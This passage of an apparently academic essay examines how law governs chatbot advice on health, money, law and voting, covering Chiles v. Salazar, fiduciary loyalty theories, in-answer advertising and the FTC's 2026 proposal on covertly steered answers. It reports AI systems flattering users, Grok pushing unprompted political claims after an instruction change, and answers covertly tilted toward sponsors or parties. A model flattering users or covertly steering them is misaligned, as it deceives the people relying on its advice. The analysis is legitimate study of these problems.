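The Supreme Court went further in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who only talks with her clients. In 2019 the state forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them support a minor who was exploring an identity or changing gender. Colorado said it was regulating a treatment associated with depression and suicide attempts. On 31 March 2026 the justices ruled for Chiles, eight to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech based on viewpoint, since she could express one view of a client's identity but not the other. The lower courts must now apply a much stricter test, which few such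 laws survive.

Colorado had compared its law to licensing and malpractice, the older ways of controlling bad care. Gorsuch answered that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications and that a state may not use them to dictate a professional's opinions. Malpractice suits, he said, leave room for free speech because the patient must prove that a breach of duty injured him, whereas Colorado could fine Chiles or take her licence for what she said. He also noted that psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a disorder, and that on Colorado's theory a state could then have forbidden counsellors to affirm gay clients.

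Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, thought medical regulation always favours some views over others. A state may punish a dietician who tells an anorexic patient to eat less without being accused of censorship. She wrote that patients want "competence, not debate" from a doctor and are in no position to weigh every opinion themselves. Her examples are hard to answer, because a malpractice suit comes only after the patient has been hurt. But the history Gorsuch recounted shows that a profession can agree on something harmful. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, left room for a middle position. She agreed that Colorado had discriminated by viewpoint but thought a viewpoint-neutral rule on what counsellors say would raise a more difficult question.

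Critics expect the ruling to do damage beyond counselling. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that it greatly reduces the power of governments and professions to limit what practitioners tell clients. A Yale Journal on Regulation post examines the consequences for disciplinary proceedings and malpractice suits.

For chatbots, the ruling separates rules about who may treat patients from rules about what patients may be told. A state that let only licensed humans provide psychotherapy would be regulating qualifications, though a chatbot provider could object that its product, like Chiles, only talks. A law ordering chatbots to recommend radiotherapy over surgery would be much harder to defend.

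### American laws on AI therapists, doctors and lawyers

Illinois took the licensing route before *Chiles*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (HB1806), which became law in August 2025, aims to protect people from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". It lets only licensed professionals provide therapy and forbids them to leave treatment decisions to AI. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), Nevada adopted a similar measure in 2025, and Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont did so in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly passed *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* two months after the state lost *Chiles*, and put part of it in the same section of the state's code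 as the conversion therapy ban. The new law is easier to defend than the ban because it applies regardless of the opinion the AI expresses.

It is unclear whether these laws apply when a general chatbot comforts an unhappy user. Illinois defines therapy broadly, as a service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, but exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told the Daily Herald that the ban could be hard to enforce, and wondered whether companies could comply by adding disclaimers.

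Other states regulate claims of expertise instead of the advice. Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health* explains that California's AB 489, signed in October 2025, forbids developers to state or imply that an AI's output comes from a licensed health professional. Nebraska's April 2026 law requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI and forbids them to present themselves as designed for professional mental health care, according to Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health*. Such rules are constitutionally secure because they target false or misleading commercial claims. They do little for the patient with prostate cancer, who knows that he is talking to software and relies on it anyway.

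New York's legislature has considered the most ambitious approach, the State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A*, which would make companies liable when a chatbot impersonates certain licensed professionals. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the bill would also cover any "substantive" answer that would count as unlicensed practice if a human gave it. Users could sue for their losses, and a notice saying that the chatbot isn't human would be no defence.

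Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objects that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The objection is fair, because a chatbot that explained the side effects of prostate surgery to a patient might be repeating a public leaflet or practising medicine, depending on how closely it tailored the explanation to his case. A cautious provider would block both kinds of answer. The New York bill has been in the Senate's Rules Committee since 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reported that no state had passed a law on liability for harm from AI tools so far that year.

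Lawsuits have not settled the matter either. In 2023 an Illinois law firm, MillerKing, sued DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", for practising law without a licence. A federal judge dismissed the case because the firm had not shown that DoNotPay had harmed it. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman who wanted to reopen a disability claim she had settled. Licensing laws exist mainly to protect clients, but the plaintiffs in these cases were a competitor and a user's opponent in litigation.

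### The pension saver under EU law

EU law on investment advice is more detailed than most laws about what a good recommendation requires. The main statute is MiFID II, a directive on financial markets that has applied since January 2018. Suppose the man of fifty lives in the Netherlands, has €120,000 to invest in his own name, wants to retire at 67 and must repay €50,000 of his mortgage at 55. He asks which fund to buy.

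The adviser must work out whether she is giving investment advice. Telling a client that shares have usually beaten bonds over long periods is general information. If she tells him to buy Fund X, and presents it as suitable for him or bases the choice on his circumstances, she is making a personal recommendation and the suitability test applies.

She then has to ask him what he understands about funds, whether he has owned any, what he earns and owes, how large a loss he could bear, when he needs the money and how much risk he accepts. Since 2022 she has also had to ask whether he wants sustainable investments. If she doesn't get the information she needs, she is not allowed to recommend anything.

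The answers change the recommendation. Someone who knows only that he is fifty might reasonably recommend putting everything in a global share fund, because he has 17 years until retirement. But if share prices fell by 40% just before his mortgage payment, his €120,000 would shrink to €72,000, and he would have €22,000 left after repaying the €50,000. The only one of the two plans that suits him is to keep €50,000 in a savings account and put €70,000 in the same fund, which would leave him €42,000 after the same crash and the payment.

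She must also consider whether a cheaper or simpler equivalent would do. If the €70,000 grows by 5% a year before costs, it will be worth about €126,000 by the time he is 67 in a fund that charges 1.5% a year, and about €153,000 in one that charges 0.3%. Before he buys, she must give him a written report explaining how the recommendation fits his circumstances. She must disclose conflicts of interest, and if she calls her advice independent, she may not keep commissions from the fund companies.

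The law judges her by what she asked and how she reasoned, so she has not broken the rules just because shares crash and he loses money on the €70,000. A regulator can apply the same test to a chatbot by reading the conversation and checking whether the chatbot asked about the mortgage before it named a fund.

A bank that puts a chatbot on its website already has to meet the suitability test, because using an automated system does not reduce its responsibility under EU rules. It is less clear whether those rules bind OpenAI when ChatGPT answers the same question. The answer may well be a personal recommendation, since it is based on what the man said about himself and only he receives it. But the directive requires authorisation only from firms that provide investment services as a regular business, and OpenAI can argue that it provides a general assistant. If that argument succeeded, the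 suitability test would protect the saver at his bank but not in the app, where he is more likely to ask.

### Japan's reserved professions

Japan relies heavily on rules about who may do certain work. Article 72 of the Attorney Act forbids anyone but attorneys to handle legal cases as a business for reward. Companies that sold AI software for checking contracts worried that this covered them, and in August 2023 the Justice Ministry published a guideline. Under the guideline, a service breaks the law only if the provider seeks a reward, the matter involves an actual or likely legal dispute, and the software does legal work such as giving an expert opinion on the matter. A free service can meet the reward condition if, for example, it leads users to a paid one. Software that compares a draft with stored templates and marks the differences is normally allowed. A more powerful tool is also normally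 allowed if an attorney uses it and checks the results.

Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners Act allows only doctors to practise medicine. The health ministry's guidance on remote services lets other people give general medical information and suggest seeing a doctor, but they may not tell an individual which illness he probably has. In 2018 the ministry added that a doctor who uses AI in diagnosis makes the final judgment and is responsible for it. A chatbot that used a patient's test results to tell him to choose surgery would come close to doing what the ministry forbids unlicensed people to do.

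Japan's Financial Instruments and Exchange Act requires people who advise on securities under a paid contract to register. It exempts newspapers, magazines and books that anyone can buy at any time, nearly the same line that the US Supreme Court drew in *Lowe*. The financial regulator extends this distinction to investment software, so a program that anyone can buy off the shelf needs no registration, but one that depends on continuing support from the seller may. A subscription chatbot that its provider keeps updating is closer to the supported software, although its subscribers pay for much more than investment advice.

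### Why voting is different

The professional model suits advice on money, health and law because each field has an established body of knowledge and recognised ways of telling good work from bad. Those standards apply even when the best choice depends on what the client values. A British trial followed 1,643 men with early prostate cancer for about 15 years, and roughly 3% died of the disease whether they had started with surgery, radiotherapy or monitoring. Surgery more often causes incontinence, and radiotherapy more often causes bowel trouble. A competent doctor can't tell a patient which of these side effects he should mind more, but she knows that she must explain both risks and ask him.

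So the voter's question isn't unsuitable for professional advice just because it depends on her values. A competent political adviser clearly has some duties, such as not naming a party that isn't standing and mentioning both parties when two are one point apart. But no profession trains people to choose parties for others, and there is no accepted list of issues on which to compare parties. Campaign consultants have expertise, but they work for candidates. When Gemini and the proximity formula chose different parties for the same German voter, no agreed standard could show which was right. A medical board could refer a disagreement about treatment to clinical trials, but no trial can show which party a voter should have chosen.

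The absence of a measurable loss also matters more after *Chiles*. Gorsuch accepted malpractice suits because the patient has to prove an injury. A voter who got poor advice has no injury she could prove in court, so a state that wanted to punish the advice would have to fine the provider for what the chatbot said, without proof of injury. The justices objected to this feature of Colorado's counselling law.

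A licence would be even worse. Someone would have to decide who is fit to advise voters, and the people in power would have a strong interest in that decision, whether a minister or a board made it. The state can show that a surgeon who fails an anatomy exam is dangerous, but any comparable exam in politics would test opinions. In *Chiles*, the justices noted that apparently no state had passed a law to license counsellors before 1976, and they found that tradition too recent to justify restricting what counsellors say. American states have never licensed people to advise voters, so they would have no such tradition to cite.

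The best reply is that the chatbot's answer to the voter is personal in the sense that mattered in *Lowe*. She told it her circumstances, and it exercised judgment on them for her alone. This is right, and it weakens any provider's comparison of itself to a newspaper. But White's test identifies when someone is practising a profession, so it applies only where there is a profession to practise. A friend who knows the voter well also gives her personal advice, and needs no licence. Chiles's sessions with her clients were also personal, and the justices still gave her words full protection.

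An older case comes closer to politics. In the 1940s Texas required union organisers to get a card from the state before recruiting members. R. J. Thomas, the president of the United Automobile Workers, gave a speech there without one and invited a man in the audience, by name, to join. Texas courts punished him for contempt, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four in *Thomas v. Collins* (1945). Justice Robert Jackson, whom White quoted at length in *Lowe*, agreed that a state may stop an unlicensed person from practising law or medicine, but he did not think it could stop one from telling workers their rights as he saw them and urging them to join a particular union.

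## The adviser theory: loyalty without a licence

A state that can't license political advisers may still be able to punish one who secretly works against the person he advises. In *Speech Engines* (2014), Grimmelmann argued that a search engine advises its users, so the company running it owes them a similar duty of loyalty, even without a licence. A chatbot gives advice much more directly, and since 2025 several scholars have argued that chatbot providers owe their users loyalty too.

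### Conduit, editor or adviser

Grimmelmann thought the debate about Google was stuck between two theories. The conduit theory, which benefits websites, compares a search engine to a telephone network that has to connect every caller on the same terms, and it leads to search neutrality. The editor theory, which benefits search companies, compares it to a magazine whose staff choose the stories, and it leads to the protection that American judges gave Baidu. Both theories mostly leave out users, who begin every search with a purpose of their own.

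Grimmelmann's 2013 column *What to Do About Google?*, in Communications of the ACM, compares a search engine to a hotel concierge. Critics may rate Le Snoot the best restaurant in town, but a guest who wants a grilled cheese sandwich is better off at Dave's Diner. A law that put Le Snoot at the top of every list would make it harder for her to find the lunch she wants. But if the concierge sent her to Le Snoot because its chef had bribed him, she would have every right to be furious.

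Grimmelmann concluded that the law should secure access and loyalty for search users. Protecting their access to good search engines mostly means restraining people other than the search company, such as officials who want to impose their own ranking. Loyalty requires the company to try to give each user what it thinks she is looking for and to keep her searches confidential.

Because search is subjective, loyalty does not require a correct ranking. Two honest companies can rank the same sites differently, and a site that falls to hundredth place has no grounds for complaint. In Grimmelmann's view, a company does wrong when it shows a user something other than what it considers most relevant to her. In *Speech Engines Goes Gold*, a post on his blog The Laboratorium, he called this "deliberately underplaying its hand".

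Google may therefore list its own flight search first if it thinks travellers will be grateful, but not if it knows they would rather see the sites it pushed down. Grimmelmann approved of the Federal Trade Commission's decision to drop its search-bias case, because Google's rivals had shown only that they disagreed with its rankings. The European Commission did not have to prove bad faith, so the same results page could be illegal under EU law and still pass Grimmelmann's test.

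### Objections to the theory in 2013

*Free Expression Scholars Conference part 3* (Tushnet 2013) contains notes of a May 2013 session where Grimmelmann discussed a draft with other free-speech scholars. Jane Bambauer, who commented on the draft, asked whether Google would ever fail his test and whether anyone would know if it did. She mentioned that in August 2012 Google began using large numbers of copyright complaints as a signal in its rankings. Grimmelmann agreed that this thwarted what users wanted and that no law required it. He still thought Google would pass, because of the influence of copyright law, but admitted that the point was hard. The admission weakens his theory, since Google had openly put copyright owners ahead of its users.

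Bambauer also thought the theory stretched trust too far. She asked whether the review site Yelp is a fiduciary too, if users' trust makes Google one. Grimmelmann's column contains a partial answer, that the duty of loyalty is weaker where advice isn't personalised. He wrote that Amazon's customers, for example, may still post joke reviews of a T-shirt.

Her third objection was that the adviser theory turns back into the conduit theory. Sensible supporters of neutrality don't believe in one perfect ranking, so they too accept a range of results and object only to those outside it. Grimmelmann replied that the theories differ more on subjects other than search bias, such as spam, where a conduit might owe something even to a spammer's website but an adviser owes it nothing.

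Tushnet doubted that honesty was enough. If a thermometer shows scalding water as warm, its maker's honesty doesn't help the person who gets burned. She also doubted that users always know best what they want, and pointed out that few teachers would judge their teaching by student evaluations alone.

### Information fiduciaries and their critics

The law professor Jack Balkin based a similar duty on the handling of personal data. Doctors, lawyers and accountants learn their clients' secrets to serve them, and the law forbids them to use those secrets against the clients. In 2016 Balkin argued that companies such as Facebook and Google are "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to their users. As an example of disloyalty, he and Jonathan Zittrain described a map service that sends a driver past a pancake restaurant because the restaurant paid it $20. In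 December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill based on the idea, but Congress did not pass it.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen attacked the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). In *Symposium*, a summary of their argument, they pointed out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders. Only advertisers pay Facebook, so what is good for users is often bad for shareholders, and Balkin had ruled out ending the advertising model. They added that a doctor needs a patient's secrets to treat him, whereas Facebook could connect people without tracking them. They also feared that the fiduciary label would make lawmakers complacent about the companies' market power.

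Andrew Tuch replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that corporate law does not let directors break other laws to enrich shareholders, so a legal duty to users would come first. Many listed banks already manage clients' savings as fiduciaries while earning profits for their shareholders. His reply answers the legal objection better than the economic one, because a company that owes its users loyalty will still look for permitted ways to profit from them. Regulators supervise banks closely partly for that reason.

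Grimmelmann, in *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary*, agreed with Balkin about data but thought recommendations were harder to deal with. Almost every recommendation a platform makes affects its income, so a ban on all conflicts of interest would stop it from giving most of the advice users want. If a vague disclosure in the terms of service were enough to satisfy the duty of loyalty, the duty would require almost nothing. He therefore went back to asking whether the company had been honest about its own judgment.

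### Does the theory fit a chatbot better?

Some of these objections are weaker for a chatbot than for Facebook. The voter consults it for individual advice and has to tell it what she wants before it can help, and many users pay for it. Marks argues in the 2026 article *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that Balkin's proposal never became law because platforms lacked a defined purpose and users had not really delegated anything to them. Companies now market AI as an adviser or therapist, which invites the trust that fiduciary law protects. Marks would let courts decide case by case whether a company owes fiduciary duties, based on how it markets and designs its system and how people rely on it. These duties would bar kickbacks, and the company could not escape them through its terms of service.

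In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that a provider takes on the duty by designing a system that seems attentive and encourages people to depend on it. He thinks the provider of a general assistant owes the duty to someone who has used it for months and entrusted it with personal details. He limits the duty this way partly to meet Khan and Pozen's objections. The limit could exclude a voter who first opens a chatbot a week before the election, though she needs honest advice as much as a regular user does. Grimmelmann's theory would protect both the voter and the regular user.

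Chatbots write their own answers and may remember their users, and people consult them in confidence. These facts are relevant to the case for loyalty.

Because a chatbot writes its answers, the voter depends on it more than on a search engine, where she could open the next link. Bambauer's doubt about conduits also no longer applies, since a service that composes its own answer does more than carry other people's words. But the constitutional argument becomes harder. In *Listeners' Choices Online* (2025), Grimmelmann accepts regulation of disloyal or dishonest services that select other people's speech, but largely leaves aside a company's own speech. If ChatGPT's answer is OpenAI's speech, *Tornillo* protects OpenAI's choice of what to say.

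Balkin hoped that fiduciary status would help privacy rules survive First Amendment challenges, but Khan and Pozen doubted it. *Chiles* supports their doubt, because the justices fully protected a licensed counsellor's words against a rule that favoured one viewpoint. A duty of honesty is less vulnerable to such challenges, because it would forbid a rigged match but allow an open endorsement, whichever party gained. Whitney and Simpson (2019), in *Search Engines and Free Speech Coverage*, used the comparison with fiduciaries only to show how weak the comparison with newspapers is.

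Tushnet's thermometer is also more relevant when an AI writes the answer, because a sentence about Party A's tax policy can be true or false, while a ranking hardly ever is. Honesty wouldn't correct an unintended bias either, such as Grok's towards the Communists in Japan. Lange's duty of care would cover this case, because it requires a provider to look for harmful patterns that no single user can see. A provider that could look and doesn't has already breached it.

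Memory strengthens the case for loyalty, because the advice becomes more personal and a regular user finds it harder to leave. Lange would also require the provider to announce important changes in advance and explain them. OpenAI would then have to tell someone who relied on ChatGPT at the last election if it had since changed how ChatGPT handles voting questions. But memory can make advice less honest. In the Princeton test, it moved ChatGPT's answers slightly towards the user's own party.

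Confidentiality is the part of Balkin's theory that fits chatbots most easily. The voter reveals political opinions that she might not tell her friends. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), which analyses AI systems using the law on people who act for others, warns that an AI system might use such information for personalised marketing or to train new models. But confidentiality conflicts with the duty of care because, as Lange concedes, a provider looking for hidden harms must watch its users more closely. For voting advice the conflict is manageable, since a provider can count how often its chatbot names each party without recording who asked.

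### Advertising inside the answer

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called the combination of advertising and AI "unsettling". Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* reports that Perplexity, an AI search company, started experimenting with advertisements in 2024 and that Microsoft's Copilot followed some months later. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT recommends. It also said it would not show them near topics such as politics and health. In the EU, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in its risk assessment.

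Suppose a runner asks ChatGPT to recommend shoes, and it judges that Pair X suits her best, but the maker of Pair Y has bought an advertisement. OpenAI passes Grimmelmann's test if ChatGPT recommends X and shows a labelled advertisement for Y underneath, but fails if ChatGPT recommends Y as the best pair for her, however good Y is.

Labelling an advertisement doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Grimmelmann observed that Google's paid and unpaid results are substitutes. An advertisement under a ChatGPT answer may likewise get more clicks if the answer doesn't give the runner what they need. OpenAI could therefore benefit from weakening its answers, without ever recommending Y.

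Labels also work less well when the advertisement is part of the answer. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) studies how to place advertisements inside a chatbot's text. Its example is a reply about a family holiday in New York that moves from sights to hotels, so the advertisement has to fit the topic as it changes. The paper accepts that platforms must mark where they insert advertisements. The family would learn from a mark beside the hotel that someone had paid, but not which hotel the chatbot would have named otherwise.

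*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) suggests a way to find out. In tests of twelve models, a user's instruction of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words) removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all of them. The models could evidently have given an unsponsored answer all along, which is close to what Grimmelmann meant by underplaying a hand. The finding is only partly reassuring, because someone who trusts her adviser has no reason to type the instruction. The study also identifies harmful sponsored products as a problem that teaching users to ask differently would not solve.

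Commissions are harder to judge. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged sellers a fee on each sale and said that products available this way would get no preference. But where several sellers offered the same product, ChatGPT would consider, among other factors, whether each had enabled the payment feature. OpenAI said this was for the user's convenience, and it may well have believed so. If so, the practice would not be disloyal under Grimmelmann's test, but under *Capital Gains* an investment adviser would have to disclose the fee whatever he believed.

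Charging every seller the same commission rate would reduce the problem without removing it. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, the provider earns €5 on a €100 pair of shoes, €10 on a €200 pair, and nothing if the runner learns that her old pair will last another year.

Lange would require a provider to eliminate a conflict if it can, and otherwise to insulate its decisions from it, for example by separating the staff responsible for revenue from those who design the answers. If neither works, the provider would have to stop the activity. Keeping advertisements away from politics is an example of elimination. But every provider gains when people keep using its chatbot, and Lange thinks this interest is especially hard to insulate because it is closely tied to what companies train their systems to achieve. OpenAI said in January that it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent, but users have no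 way to check this.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues instead for changing who controls the AI. It calls for broad public access to computing power and independent models, common technical standards, and rules that stop large platforms from shutting out competitors. These proposals continue Khan and Pozen's argument about market power and would give users the access Grimmelmann wanted for them. They would help the runner more than the voter, since competing models in Japan leaned towards the same party.

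### Serving the voter or challenging her

The duty of loyalty clearly forbids OpenAI from instructing ChatGPT to favour Party A while telling the voter that it is finding her best match. An investigator with access to the system could delete the instruction and ask again. If ChatGPT then named Party B, the voter would have the evidence that Bambauer doubted anyone would find. A court can also order a disloyal fiduciary to give up its profit even if the client lost nothing, so the voter would not have to put a price on her vote. That remedy would work if Party A had paid OpenAI, but not if OpenAI's managers had acted from conviction, because there would be no profit to give up.

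It is harder to say what a loyal chatbot should do with the voter's wishes. She wants a lower consumption tax and more spending on childcare, but Japanese law reserves revenue from the national consumption tax for social security, which includes support for families with children. A well-informed friend would tell her this, but a chatbot that only matched her wishes to manifestos might never mention it.

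Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, wants a loyal chatbot to admit uncertainty and "gently challenge the user's impulses". It should act as an adviser, not a moral authority, so it could warn someone about vaping and still answer her question. Most people agree that addiction is bad for the addict, but they don't agree about immigration. If the chatbot told the voter that tighter rules would harm the economy, it might be giving her a relevant fact or reflecting the provider's politics.

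A reasonable rule would let the chatbot point out when a voter's wishes conflict or when a party is unlikely to deliver them, and then leave her to decide what matters most. The chatbot would argue against the wishes themselves only if she asked. The provider could test the chatbot's fairness with pairs of voters who hold opposite views, as Anthropic does with pairs of requests. A voter who wants tighter immigration rules and one who wants looser rules should hear equally often about the drawbacks of what they want.

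Flattery is harder to rule out, because it pleases the person it misleads. People who rate sample answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, so training on their ratings produces flattery even at a company that sells no advertising. Grimmelmann's test could allow flattery, since a user may find a flattering answer the most relevant. The test works only if it measures the answer against the question she asked, namely which party fits her wishes.

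In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Lange would call this a failure of care, because ratings are an imperfect guide to what is good for people. It would have been disloyalty if OpenAI had known about the problem and left it alone to keep users coming back. OpenAI acted within days, but a milder tendency to agree could last much longer without anyone complaining. If the voter mentions that her family has always supported Party A, a loyal chatbot should still tell her that Party A matches her at 62% and Party B at 61%.

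## Deception law: the American proposal on steered answers

Scholars still disagree about whether chatbot providers owe their users loyalty, but American law already forbids companies to deceive their customers. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement that would apply this ban to providers that secretly steer their chatbots' answers. If OpenAI secretly instructed ChatGPT to favour Party A but told the voter it was finding her best match, the FTC could treat that as illegal deception, whichever party it favoured. Critics fear that the policy would also let the government decide which political answers are acceptable.

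### From a slogan to a promise

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business conduct, and the FTC has used the same test of deception since the 1980s. A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect which product she chooses or how she uses it. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group that objects to the proposal, acknowledges that the FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually misled. The voter would therefore avoid the problems of proof that hinder a private lawsuit. But only the FTC can enforce Section 5, and for a first deception it normally seeks an order to stop, with fines if the company breaks the order.

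The FTC's argument begins with how AI companies advertise their products. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". From these descriptions, it infers that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, the best answers their technology and resources allow.

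According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC notes that people trust AI with questions about health, money and personal relationships. It cites one developer's finding that users accept answers without further fact-checking more than 90% of the time. The FTC accepts that AI systems pursue several aims at once and that users often expect this. But it thinks users reasonably expect accuracy to come first unless a company tells them otherwise.

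Under the FTC's proposal, a company deceives users if it deliberately designs its AI system to put an undisclosed aim ahead of theirs. The FTC's main example is a developer that trains a model to "correct" factual answers for what the developer sees as historical injustices. Giving in to public pressure, promoting its own policy preferences or trying to comply with a state law would not excuse the company. The theory doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that invented facts caused by technical limits don't in themselves violate Section 5, but misleading users about how often they occur might.

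The last step is materiality. The test would be whether the voter would have used ChatGPT in the same way had she known about the instruction, not whether she would have voted differently. She probably would have used it differently, since few people would ask for a match from a service they knew was rigged.

### What a provider would have to disclose

A provider could still pursue other aims if it told users about them. The summary in the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) requires the provider to make clear that it is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later appears only in the fine print. The more an aim would surprise users, the more prominent and persistent the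 notice must be.

Steptoe points out that the FTC gives little guidance on what notice would be adequate in practice. For voting advice, the safest course would be to put the notice in every answer, because a voter may ask only once in several years.

### Executive Order 14365 and Colorado

The proposal comes from Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025. The order seeks a single national policy on AI in place of differing state laws. It directed the FTC to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC had 90 days to do this, as Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, and published its answer nearly four months late. The order instructs federal officials and imposes no duties on providers or states.

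The FTC (2026) was mainly concerned with Colorado's law, which it said appears to "coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" to serve the state's ideological aims. It argues that a company liable for discriminatory results may distort accurate answers to avoid them, and that doing so secretly deceives its customers. Because a state can't require what federal law forbids, the FTC considers such a law invalid where it conflicts with federal law.

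Colorado replaced its original act in May 2026 with a narrower one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new act covers automated systems that materially influence decisions on jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and similar matters, and it excludes systems not intended for these uses. It therefore doesn't require anyone to change a chatbot's voting advice. But the same argument could apply to a future state law that did, such as one requiring chatbots to name at least three parties.

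The argument for overriding state law is weak even on the FTC's own terms. Sayyed (2026) observes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that disclosure cures the deception, so a company can comply with Colorado's law and tell its users that it does. Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, also doubts that a policy statement can displace state law. The order separately calls for Congress to pass a law overriding state rules, which suggests that a policy statement would not be enough.

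The FTC's two commissioners voted unanimously to seek comments on the proposed statement, and the comment period closed on 31 July. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, still described the statement as a proposal on 19 August, and the FTC does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn it by early December. Even a final version would not bind providers or courts. It would explain how the FTC intends to use Section 5, and a judge could reject the theory in the first case.

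### Who decides what is accurate

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They have long supported action against companies that lie about their products, but they argue that this policy would make the government a judge of truth.

The groups argue that developers turn a text predictor into a useful assistant by choosing which answers to reward, so a company has no neutral version to return to. Individual claims in an answer can be right or wrong, but the groups think calling the whole model accurate makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate.

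The groups then imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency announces that newspapers have promised the truth, that readers rely on the promise, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Most Americans would call that censorship. The groups add that the FTC's examples, such as "equity" and historical injustices, come from one side of a political argument, which makes the policy look like viewpoint discrimination. A later FTC could use the policy against chatbots whose answers on vaccines or climate science displeased a different president.

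The groups also object to making a company announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy. The government may require businesses to make factual, uncontroversial disclosures, but this announcement could force a company to confess to something it does not believe. The groups would rather require providers to publish the instructions they give their chatbots, which already exist and are a matter of fact. This is a good alternative for the voter, since anyone could read an instruction to favour Party A, although publishing the instructions would not reveal a preference that came from training.

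On the FTC's authority, they cite a case involving another agency, the FCC. In 2005 the FCC issued a policy statement on open access to the internet, and three years later it issued an order enforcing those principles against the cable company Comcast, which had interfered with file-sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010 because policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". The FTC is in a stronger position than the FCC was, because Congress did give it power over deception, so the precedent matters more for the attempt to override Colorado.

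Their last objection is that the policy could change how companies behave even if no case reached court. An investigation is expensive even for a company that would win, and the FTC concedes that the line between bias and legitimate design "may be difficult to draw". A cautious provider would therefore adjust its chatbot to suit the officials in power.

The groups doubt that those officials would be even-handed. In May 2025 Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Few known cases better fit the FTC's description of steering. Yet according to the groups, neither the FTC nor anyone else in the administration acted against xAI, and the Defense Department gave it a $200 million contract two months later. Trump has denounced Anthropic as a left-wing company, and the government has labelled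 it a supply-chain risk. That dispute was largely about military uses of Claude, so it is weaker evidence of how the FTC would treat chatbot answers. The FTC hasn't yet brought a case on its new theory, and its first choice of target will be better evidence.

### Policing promises

The best defence of the proposal is that it regulates companies' promises without restricting their opinions. OpenAI could openly build a chatbot that campaigns for Party A, but it could not market that chatbot as a neutral tool for matching voters with parties. Sayyed criticises much of the proposal but agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when it pursues aims materially different from the ones they expect, and that good motives don't excuse misleading them.

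The FTC's earlier AI cases worked this way. It acted against DoNotPay and Workado over claims that someone could check. DoNotPay claimed to offer a robot lawyer, and the FTC did not have to decide any legal question the robot had answered. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said it was 53% accurate in tests on general text.

The phrase "thinking partner" is harder to check. Sayyed thinks much of the marketing the FTC quotes is puffery, vague boasting that the law ignores because nobody takes it literally. He also argues that the 90% figure shows that people rely on chatbots, but not what they believe about how companies train them. TechFreedom objects that the FTC polices commercial speech, such as advertisements, and hasn't explained how the First Amendment would let it go further. The ACLU (2026) notes that only some uses of AI involve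 protected speech.

The theory would be stronger if the FTC relied on specific claims. "Based on your three wishes, Party A is your closest match" describes how the chatbot reached its answer, and the provider's records can show whether that description is true. If a provider replied that the chatbot's sentence isn't the company's statement, it could hardly then claim the same sentence as its protected editorial speech.

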